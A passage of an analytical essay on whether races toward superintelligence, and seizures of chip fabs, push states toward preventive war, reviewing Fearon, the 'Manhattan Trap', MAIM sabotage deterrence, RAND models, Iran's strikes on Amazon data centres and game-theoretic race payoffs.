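Bystanders may also conclude that waiting is dangerous, whatever the seizer's motive. They have one fewer facility to buy from, and they have seen that a government can seize one. Jervis makes a similar point when he writes that states seeking buffer zones alarm others, who fear the precedent.

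Governments have entered races on weaker evidence than a seizure. *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a race against a supposed German programme. Germany had made no seizure that proved it was close to a bomb, and it turned out not to be.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

Several writers have applied these arguments to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's framework and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has built superintelligence, mostly because of commitment problems.

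Katzke and Futerman make the fullest case for this view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which responds to proposals for an American crash programme, including one modelled on the Manhattan Project from a congressional commission on China. They argue that anyone who accepts the reasons for racing must also accept that racing gives rivals a reason to attack.

On this view, the case for racing needs two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That requires the system to improve too fast for others to match and to be able to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. The second is that governments are rational, put survival first and understand what superintelligence would do. If other governments didn't understand it, the United States would have nobody to race against.

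But if both premises are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would have to act against data centres and chip factories before it was finished, because afterwards they would be unable to resist. Full-scale nuclear war would be as bad for them as losing the race, but a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike might look like a better gamble. Katzke and Futerman call this a pre-emptive attack, though on Levy's definition it would be preventive.

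They see three ways the leader could escape. The rival might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. The project might stay secret, which they think unlikely given the electricity, buildings, supplies and staff it would need. Or the rival might believe it can still win, which requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either. If rivals can steal the research, the leader loses its advantage, and if they can't, they may turn to force.

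A seizure would make each of these escapes harder. An army can't occupy a fab in secret, and the news would alert any government that had not been paying attention. A rival that has just lost its main source of chips is also less likely to think it can still win, and it can't steal a fab's machines over a network as it might steal a trained model.

However, the argument is weaker than it looks, because Katzke and Futerman assume their premises without defending them. They do this to show that the case for racing undermines itself. People who expect AI to improve gradually can reject both the race and the attack, since other states would have time to keep up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that superintelligence might develop slowly, but still warns of an intense security dilemma and an arms race. That seems right, because fear can cause an arms race even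 when nobody is about to gain a decisive advantage.

Whether a threatened state attacks also depends heavily on the cost of war. In the two-period model, a rival's superintelligence would push *q* to about zero. The declining state would then have nothing to gain by fighting next year, so waiting would avoid the cost of war altogether. It attacks now only if 2*p* − *c* > 1. With *p* = 0.7, the cost must be below 0.4, so its leaders would need to be fairly confident that a strike on a nuclear power would stay limited.

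They would also need the strike to be decisive. In the model, a war decides who gets both prizes, but bombing data centres may only delay a project until its owner rebuilds them, and the owner will then be angrier and better defended. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence of what governments would risk, because players don't suffer the consequences of a real war.

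RAND researchers have since studied when a preventive attack over AI would be likely, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) tries to turn the threat of sabotage into deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Katzke and Futerman favor an agreement instead. They think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does. In their example, two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

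With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But this result depends on valuing winning alone at only 2, which reflects the dangers of war, of losing control of the system and of a few people at home gaining too much power. If a government values winning alone at 9, it needs better than even odds that its rival will hold back. If it values winning alone at more than 10, it will race whatever the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, so the disagreement with those who favour racing is largely about what victory would be worth.

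An agreement would need inspection. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. This is hard to reconcile with how compute works now. If the same data centre can serve customers in the morning and train a military system at night, inspectors would have to check what it is running as well as where it is.

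### How often states actually attack

States put up with large changes in power more often than these arguments suggest. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found three pre-emptive wars among the interstate wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

Even the outbreak of war in 1914 is a doubtful example of pure pre-emption. Fearon finds no leaders in July 1914 who thought the advantage of striking first made war inevitable. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then, and they worried that looking like the aggressor would hurt them politically. In his view, first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

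The United States also let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union. *Historical Trends on Preemption* reports that US leaders never seriously considered preventive war, and says the main reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. If so, Katzke and Futerman's account, in which governments calculate only for survival, leaves out an important moral constraint.

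Reiter counted only pre-emptive wars in the narrow sense, and preventive wars seem to be much more common, so his count is less reassuring about seizures than it first appears. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* examines 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars and estimates that 29%, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33%. The share after 1945 was between 30% and 39%. If Reiter is roughly right about pre-emption, most of the 23 must have been preventive.

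A government still can't tell from this how likely a rival is to attack it. A doctor who knows that 29% of his patients with lung disease worked in mines doesn't know what share of miners fall ill. To find the risk, someone would have to count all the large shifts in power, including those that didn't lead to war, which probably far outnumbered the wars.

One of Reiter's three cases looks a lot like a seizure that drew in a rival. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces were taking over North Korea and approaching the Chinese border. China was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons, but it sent in a large army.

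A state that doesn't attack may still race. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States began a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb rather than bombing Soviet laboratories. Jervis recounts that opponents of the programme thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb first, while supporters thought that would almost certainly be catastrophic. The supporters won, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953.

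## The view that the threat of sabotage holds everyone back

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state falling behind in developing superintelligence will disable its rival's project before the rival can finish it, and that states will hold back if they expect this. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The United States, by contrast, responded to the Soviet atomic bomb by racing. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

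### How mutual sabotage would work

The argument begins with the fear, described by Katzke and Futerman, that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others, whatever it had promised. Other states would also be in danger if it lost control of the system, so even its allies would have reason to worry.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that rivals also have the means to stop such a project. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too big and hot to put underground easily. Most labs have lax security. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

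A threatened state would escalate in steps, starting with espionage, which intelligence agencies carry out anyway. If it didn't like what it found, it could use cyberattacks to spoil the training of a new model, and if those failed, it could physically attack the data centres. Each step would show the rival that the objection was serious and give it a chance to stop or negotiate.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep this from turning into a war. States would tell each other in advance how they would respond to dangerous projects, and would build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also let rivals see enough of what the data centres were doing to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against fortifying AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.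 A state would therefore deliberately leave its own project open to attack, because rivals that know they can stop it later have less reason to attack it now.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment, whereas MAIM works by threatening to stop a project before its owner can benefit. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM can therefore deter even if the victim would never learn who sabotaged the project. They hope MAIM will last for some years, until governments have a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

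### What MAIM predicts for captured compute

*Superintelligence Strategy* is about states' own AI projects, but the same reasoning applies to a state that seizes someone else's chip factory. Its rival could spend ten years building a replacement, but it would be much quicker to try to stop the captured factory from working. Withholding machine parts and chemicals would be the mildest way to do this, and air strikes the most violent. On this view, the rival disables the factory instead of entering the race, and a government that expects this has less to gain from seizing it.

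Suppose a working fab is worth 100 to the captor, a disabled one is worth nothing, and seizing it costs 40. If the rival has more than a 60% chance of disabling the fab straight away, the seizure isn't worth the cost. But if 70 of the 100 comes from depriving the rival of chips, the captor gets that 70 even if the rival wrecks the fab. This is more than the seizure costs, so the threat of sabotage won't deter it. The threat therefore protects a fab less when the captor has other suppliers and mainly wants its rival to go without than when the captor badly needs the chips.

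A strike on a captured fab would probably be less likely to start a nuclear war than a strike on the captor's homeland, because it would hit occupied territory. But it would kill people in the occupied country and destroy one of its most valuable industries, which is one reason threats to destroy TSMC's fabs are so contentious.

States are also unlikely to treat sabotage as a complete substitute for joining the race. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the MAIM proposal comes with two other policies, keeping advanced chips from spreading and making sure that others don't reach superintelligence first. A government that followed all three would sabotage a captured fab and build more fabs of its own. Sabotage delays a rival, and a state that is behind will want to use the delay to catch up.

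### Whether rivals can see enough

For MAIM to work, each side has to know roughly how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that either side will know this. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost far less than its American competitors. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for spies to notice. The United States alone has at least a dozen labs working on frontier models, some spread over several sites. Spies who can see enough to judge a rival's progress can probably also see enough to steal its work, so the rival will try hard to keep them out.

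A state could miss a rival's superintelligence project and end up under that rival's control, or mistake an ordinary project for one and start a war. False alarms may well be more common than misses. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that the rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it weren't. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false.

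Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They also say that most projections give rivals months or years to react once AI systems take over AI research. Their point about visibility is only half convincing, because a government that has promised to act on what it sees will do more damage when it is mistaken. The escalation ladder is a better answer because it includes milder responses than an attack. If two alarms in three are false, a government could still sensibly respond to one with more spying or a demand for an inspection, though launching missiles would be reckless.

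AI Frontiers also warns of a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. This seems less likely than it would be with nuclear missiles. Bombing a rival's data centres doesn't destroy the missiles and hackers it would use to retaliate, so striking first gives little protection, at least until the rival's hacking depends on AI in those data centres.

### Whether there is a clear line

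Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence benefits from an unmistakable red line, since a nuclear attack is obvious. But AI progress comes in small steps, so the leader could keep adding compute without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act, much as a state can take territory in slices each too small to fight over.

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They add that a line doesn't have to be exact to deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has brought down the American power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* offers a similar example.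 NATO countries haven't specified exactly when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably take more risks if it knew they never would.

Both examples involve events that are easy to recognise. Delaney thinks recursion would be much harder to identify, because labs can automate their research gradually. If AI systems did 90% of a lab's research and people approved the results, two governments could honestly disagree about whether recursion had begun. The power grid is also weak evidence, since most states have little reason to attack it in peacetime.

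The problem is much less serious for seizures. Nobody could miss an army occupying a fab, so a government could warn that it would respond to one. A purchase under naval pressure, like the one Collins and Erickson imagine for TSMC, would be harder to cover with such a warning, because officials could argue for weeks about whether it was a seizure.

### Whether a project could survive sabotage

A state might also build its AI in a way that makes sabotage fail. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the state could rebuild damaged data centres, move training elsewhere, spread it across many sites or put it somewhere well protected. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

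Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project would take so much time and money that the project would fall behind, and that a state that fortified its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is plausible while most compute is in a few very large data centres. But a government that already expected an attack might prefer a slower project to one its rivals could destroy.

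Even a very successful strike might buy little time if the chip factories kept working. Suppose a country's compute is growing 3.3 times a year, the worldwide rate, and an attack destroys 90% of it. Without the attack the country would have gone from 1 unit to 3.3 over the year, with the factories supplying the extra 2.3. After the attack it would have 2.4 units at the end of the year, and it would reach 3.3 only about ten weeks late. (This assumes that it could find buildings and electricity for the new chips.)

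Stopping the fabs as well would cause a much longer delay, because the country could not replace what it had lost. Fabs are therefore more attractive targets than data centres, both to a saboteur and to a state that wants a lasting lead. However, attacking the fabs alone works only before the country has enough chips to build superintelligence, and at that early stage a government would have the least evidence to justify the attack.

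The two camps therefore give opposite advice about security. Delaney points out that a government that preferred MAIM to a race might deliberately forgo the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch its project and, if necessary, disable it without bombs. Weaker security would also make its models easier to steal. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. In his view, nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that a first strike would fail, and MAIM would reverse this by making first strikes part of the system.

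### Whether the threat would deter or start a war

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller also doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state that stops its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to finish.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume. Each of two states gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

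Now suppose that a state that races alone might lose its project to sabotage and end up with nothing. If its rival is holding back, racing becomes the worse choice once the risk of sabotage passes 25%, because it is then worth less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if the rival is racing, a state that stops gets nothing unless its own sabotage works, and even a poor chance of finishing first looks better. The RAND objection is therefore strong when a threat demands that one side stop alone, and much weaker when both sides would stop together. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. They think racing is in nobody's interest, and they list carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative alongside cooperation.)

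The danger of war is a harder objection to answer. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's AI programme with near paranoia because neither could tell when the critical moment had come. Wildeford and Delaney add that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of an American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, so the United States might ignore their threats of sabotage.

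Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, which makes sabotage self-defence. They expect governments to accept this as they come to understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think that without agreed steps for escalation, a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to war. But sabotage would be safe only if the victim also saw it as self-defence, and a government whose companies have just lost their data centres is unlikely to.

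Delaney gives rough probabilities for the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out sabotage that delayed the American project by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that China sabotages the project and the United States backs down, and a 17% chance that China sabotages it and the United States does not. These are one researcher's guesses, but even a fairly sympathetic reader of MAIM seems to expect it to fail in dangerous ways quite often.

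Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each stays technologically close to the other and makes its own society more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces a sudden threat of total domination. States would have little need for MAIM in that case, but if superintelligence arrives suddenly, a frightened government would probably break its promise.

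### The CNAS report and China's reaction

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, brought sabotage into mainstream policy debate. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, considers how the United States and China might behave as AGI approaches, including what the United States could do if China were about to get there first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes wrote that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and called missiles and bombs the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation.

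Stokes examines strikes, but none of his nine recommendations calls for an attack, although TechRadar's headline makes this sound like a call to bomb China. In the closest one, he asks the government to run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he also wants officials to work out what intelligence would justify aggressive measures, which is the problem AI Frontiers raised.

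Stokes also recommends measures other than sabotage. He wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and he wants the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which would mean catching up with China instead of holding it back. He is more doubtful than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about the value of AGI. He thinks it would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and this might not always work. If AGI is less decisive, risking a war to prevent it is harder to justify.

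Writers at Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the CNAS report highly inflammatory and described talk of using force against civilian infrastructure as "indistinguishable from terrorism". They feared that such ideas could become official policy, noting that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of the think tank, later coordinated Asia policy at the White House. They also warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

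Beijing would object to such talk in public whatever it was planning in private, so the article is poor evidence of how China would respond to an actual attack. It is better evidence of how communication can fail. Stokes had examined strikes and stressed their dangers, but the newspaper presented him as an influential American advocating them. MAIM relies on each government understanding exactly what the other is threatening and why, and Stokes's position was misreported even though he had published his reasoning.

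### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Nobody has yet attacked a data centre to stop a superintelligence project. The closest evidence comes from Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, which RUSI's analysts interpret mainly as a message. *Data Center Warfare* (Kollars, 2026) describes the strikes as part of Iran's retaliation for the American and Israeli attack on its armed forces and senior leaders in February 2026.

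Amazon confirmed the March damage to its two sites in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Fox LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability* quotes the company describing structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires. In mid-September Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its data zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility* (2026).

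On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for the claim. Amazon did not comment, and neither American nor Bahraini officials confirmed it. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so the outage neither confirms nor refutes the claim, and another strike might have made little difference.

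The confirmed damage supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that data centres are vulnerable. Drones put some of Amazon's sites out of use for more than six months, long enough to meet the delay Delaney requires for successful sabotage. But work can continue elsewhere while a site is down. Amazon told customers to move to other regions, which is the kind of dispersal that Wildeford and Delaney expect. Fox LA quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that Amazon's cloud is designed to switch smoothly when a site fails, but that losing several data centres in the same zone could cause serious problems. A company training one very large model might also find it harder to move than a bank with a website.

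Builders and governments have reasons to stay in the Gulf despite the attacks. According to Defense.info, Washington approved chip sales to HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the Emirates partly to tie the region to American rather than Chinese AI technology. It also reports that the Pentagon has yet to fully apply the principle of attack-resistant design to AI data centres. Fox LA expects customers to spread their data over greater distances because the usual fences and guards cannot stop missiles. Kollars expects the largest data centre sites to become high-value targets and thinks the spread of new hubs could change defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

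Iran's threats are closer to MAIM than its strikes were. In April the Revolutionary Guards threatened Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other American firms, and warned their employees to leave their workplaces. Days later Iran threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, among others. If the backers shrank or moved the project because of the threat, it would be the first good sign that a threat alone can hold back a large AI data centre.

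Even that would be an imperfect test. Iran was threatening companies it accused of helping its enemies in a war, and it was not competing with the United States to build advanced AI. It hit commercial cloud facilities, with no sign that anyone was using them to train a frontier model. Because the fighting had already begun, the strikes can't show whether sabotage in peacetime would start a war. Iran also hit American companies' property in the Gulf, but a state trying to stop an American superintelligence project would probably have to attack the United States itself.

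## The view that it depends on a few conditions

A government considering an attack on a rival's AI programme has to weigh what it would lose by attacking against the harm the attack would prevent. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND, an American policy institute, set out the variables that affect whether a government would attack and use three scenarios to examine how pressure to attack could lead to war. They think such a war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly.

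That working paper appeared in May 2025. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion, but its summary mostly refers to preventive attacks, where the first version referred to preventive war. The difference matters because a government could wreck a data centre or bomb a single fab without causing a war. The later version describes war as improbable, which leaves smaller attacks more of a possibility.

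The study is about AGI programmes, but its variables also apply to a captured chip factory, because a rival would fear that either could make whoever controls it much stronger.

### The four variables

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables from the later version.

One condition is the shift in power that a government expects, including its size, speed and duration. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind can still hope to catch up. Clark concludes that the risk of conflict depends largely on whether leaders believe in powerful AI at all. Delaney notes that a larger share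 of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If Chinese leaders share these doubts, they have less reason to attack an American project than many American strategists assume.

A government also has to ask whether an attack would work. RAND's researchers suggest making attacks less promising by running AI development in dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. A state can't protect a captured fab this way, because it can't split a working fab among several sites.

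The third variable is how much an attack would harm the attacker, including through retaliation. Burdette and Demelash expect leaders to risk an attack only if they think they can avoid a general war, which could destroy them as surely as the rival would. A government that still buys chips from the captured fab would also lose that supply.

Finally, it matters whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Conflict here includes both war and the excessive demands that a stronger rival might make. A seizure affects this belief much more than a new data centre on a government's own land does, because a government that takes a neighbour's fab shows that it wants compute and will use force or threats to get it.

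A rough calculation shows how the variables combine. Suppose a government would lose 100 units if a rival gained a lead and exploited it. The government thinks the rival is 50% likely to exploit a lead, and an attack has a 50% chance of preventing one. The attack would then reduce the government's expected loss by 25, so it makes sense only if the government expects to lose less than that by attacking. If a seizure convinces the government that the rival is 80% likely to exploit its lead, the reduction rises to 40. But if the attack also has only a 20% chance of working, the reduction falls to 16.

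Because these numbers multiply, one low number can be enough to prevent an attack. This is a good reason to think preventive war is unlikely, but it is weaker if the numbers tend to rise together. They might, because a leader who thinks AGI will decide the balance of power may also be quick to assume that the rival will abuse it.

### Why a monopolist might be more likely to attack

The four variables suggest why the state in front would be more likely to attack than the state behind, even though the state behind has more to fear. A state that already has AGI knows from experience what AGI can do, and its rival's programme may still be small and easy to damage. AGI may also have strengthened the leading state's forces, so it has less to fear from retaliation. A state that is behind would have to attack a more powerful country because of something that country might soon build.

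According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence"), not knowing what AGI will do could put especially strong pressure on a state that is behind in the race to attack. But its leaders may also hesitate to take a great risk when they can't tell how large or close the danger is.

The finding is only about relative likelihood. A monopolist may well be the more likely attacker and still usually not attack. The United States, for example, let its nuclear monopoly end without a war.

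A state that seized the world's leading chip fabs would have a near-monopoly, and the finding suggests it might then attack any rival that started building replacements. The first three views mostly overlook this danger that a seizure could lead to a war started by the seizer.

The importance of all this depends on what AGI could do against nuclear weapons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) offers several views. Fearon thinks AGI won't give a state either a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence, because the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. So even a state that AGI had made far richer could not safely invade a nuclear power.

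If leaders accept Fearon's argument, they should expect a smaller shift in power and have less reason to attack. But Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it fears a disarming strike that is technically impossible.

The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed, but a state that has just lost its chip supply to a rival is unlikely to be open about its plans.

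### Hidden programmes and mistaken attacks

Burdette and Demelash cite two formal models that help explain when suspicion leads to an attack. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro ask why a state would provoke a preventive war by arming when it could avoid war by not arming.

A rival that can see everything usually won't attack. Suppose it would lose 50 from another state's new weapons programme and 20 from a preventive attack. The rival will attack any programme it sees. The other state knows this, so it doesn't start one, and there is no war. If the rival would lose only 10 from the programme, it will tolerate it, and again there is no war. A large shift in power therefore doesn't cause a war by itself if a state has to choose to bring it about and everyone can see it doing so.

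Secrecy changes this, because a rival that can't see whether there is a programme has reason to attack only when it thinks the chance of one is above 40% (40% of 50 is 20). The other state would build in secret if the rival never attacked on suspicion, but would have no reason to build if it always did. In this simple version, the two settle into a pattern where the state builds 40% of the time and the rival sometimes attacks without proof, so three in five of those attacks hit a state that has no programme.

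Mistakes of this kind become more common when attacking does less harm to the attacker. If that harm is 10 instead of 20, a 20% suspicion is enough to justify an attack, and four in five attacks made at that level of suspicion hit a state with nothing to find. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Nobody can occupy a fab in secret, so the threat of attack should deter a seizure fairly well. After a seizure, though, the rival would have to guess whether the captor was sending the chips to phone makers or to a military AI project. The captor may find it just as hard to follow the rival's efforts to build a replacement. A threat of force could therefore deter a seizure but still lead to mistaken attacks if one took place.

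### Why an attack may come late

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models one state working towards nuclear weapons over several years while another watches and can only estimate its progress. The watching state tolerates the programme while it seems far from success and becomes more willing to attack as completion gets closer.

The reason is that waiting carries little risk at first. Suppose again that the rival would lose 50 if the programme were finished and 20 if it attacked. Each year there is a 15% chance that the programme collapses or its owner gives it up. If the programme has only a 2% chance of succeeding within the year, the rival's expected loss from waiting, and attacking next year if necessary, is 17.6, so it waits. If the chance of success has risen to 20%, the expected loss from waiting is 23, so it attacks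 now.

A few quiet months after a seizure would therefore be poor evidence that the rival had accepted it. If a captured fab needs a year to restart, the rival might spend that time on sanctions, spying and bargaining, and attack only when the first advanced chips are about to appear. The delay gives diplomats some time, but it also means the most dangerous moment could come well after most people think the crisis is over.

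AI fits the model less well than nuclear weapons do, because a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to notice. A government that expects no warning of a breakthrough has more reason to attack early.

### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

Most rivals that lose access to a fab won't attack, but they still have to decide how hard to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice for two identical countries. Both choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, at which they put less effort into reducing risks. In the model, exactly one of them develops AGI.

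The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, the payoff from adopting AGI later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the added danger of losing control of AGI, people misusing it or a war between great powers.

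When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

The first part is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the extra value of winning. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, accelerating brings a benefit of 12, and the outcome depends on whether the loss from the shared risk is more or less than that.

| Cost of the shared risk | Both keep to the baseline | Only one accelerates | Both accelerate |
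|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 each | 77 for the faster country, 53 for the slower | 65 each |
| 20 | 70 each | 62 for the faster country, 38 for the slower | 50 each |

With a risk of 5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, each country does better by accelerating, although both would prefer keeping to the baseline together (70 each) to accelerating together (65 each). With a risk of 20, a country should keep to the baseline if it expects its rival to do so. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because 50 is better than 38. Game theorists call this a coordination game because keeping to the baseline together and accelerating together are both stable, and the countries have to coordinate on the better outcome.

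In the second case, a country needs to be at least 60% sure that its rival will hold back (the benefit of accelerating, 12, divided by the loss from the risk, 20). Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize ways to verify what each country is doing. Even governments that agree about the danger may race if neither can check on the other.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk is no greater when both countries race than when only one does. Under that assumption, a country whose rival is racing gains no safety by holding back. Suppose instead that the risk lowers each country's payoff by 20 if one country races and by 40 if both do. A country whose rival is racing would then get 38 by holding back and only 30 by racing, so it should hold back whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. Nobody knows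 how the risk grows with the number of racers, so nobody can tell from the model which game the United States and China are playing.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep it until AGI arrives, and they can earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Holding back is easier when AGI seems distant. In the example with a risk of 5, holding back needs to earn about 0.8 more a year than accelerating if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and 7 more if the chance is 50%. Countries can also agree that if one of them accelerates, both will do so permanently. This can deter cheating if they expect a long race and are able to detect cheating.

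A more recent RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China in which accumulating risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

The RAND race model does not include seizures, but it can help show when one would lead a rival to enter a race. Suppose a state has lost its chip supply, leaving it a 10% chance of reaching AGI first, and that winning is worth 60 more to it than losing. A crash programme that raises its chance to 15% is then worth 3, while one that raises it to 40% is worth 18. If the programme costs 10, it is worthwhile only in the second case. A seizure is therefore most likely to start a race when it hurts the rival badly but leaves it a realistic chance to recover.

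However, neither country in the model can attack the other, and the loser always gets something. A state with no way to get back into the race might stop racing and accept *B*, but it could attack instead if it expected the winner to destroy it.

### Restraint by the leader

Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three groups. A state can make the attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive than attacking. Threats of retaliation work poorly against sabotage that the victim can't trace. Proposals from 2026 develop the other two approaches more fully.

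Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call such a use of AI "trampling". They see reassuring other countries as a way to protect the United States, since even a war it would probably win would be extremely damaging.

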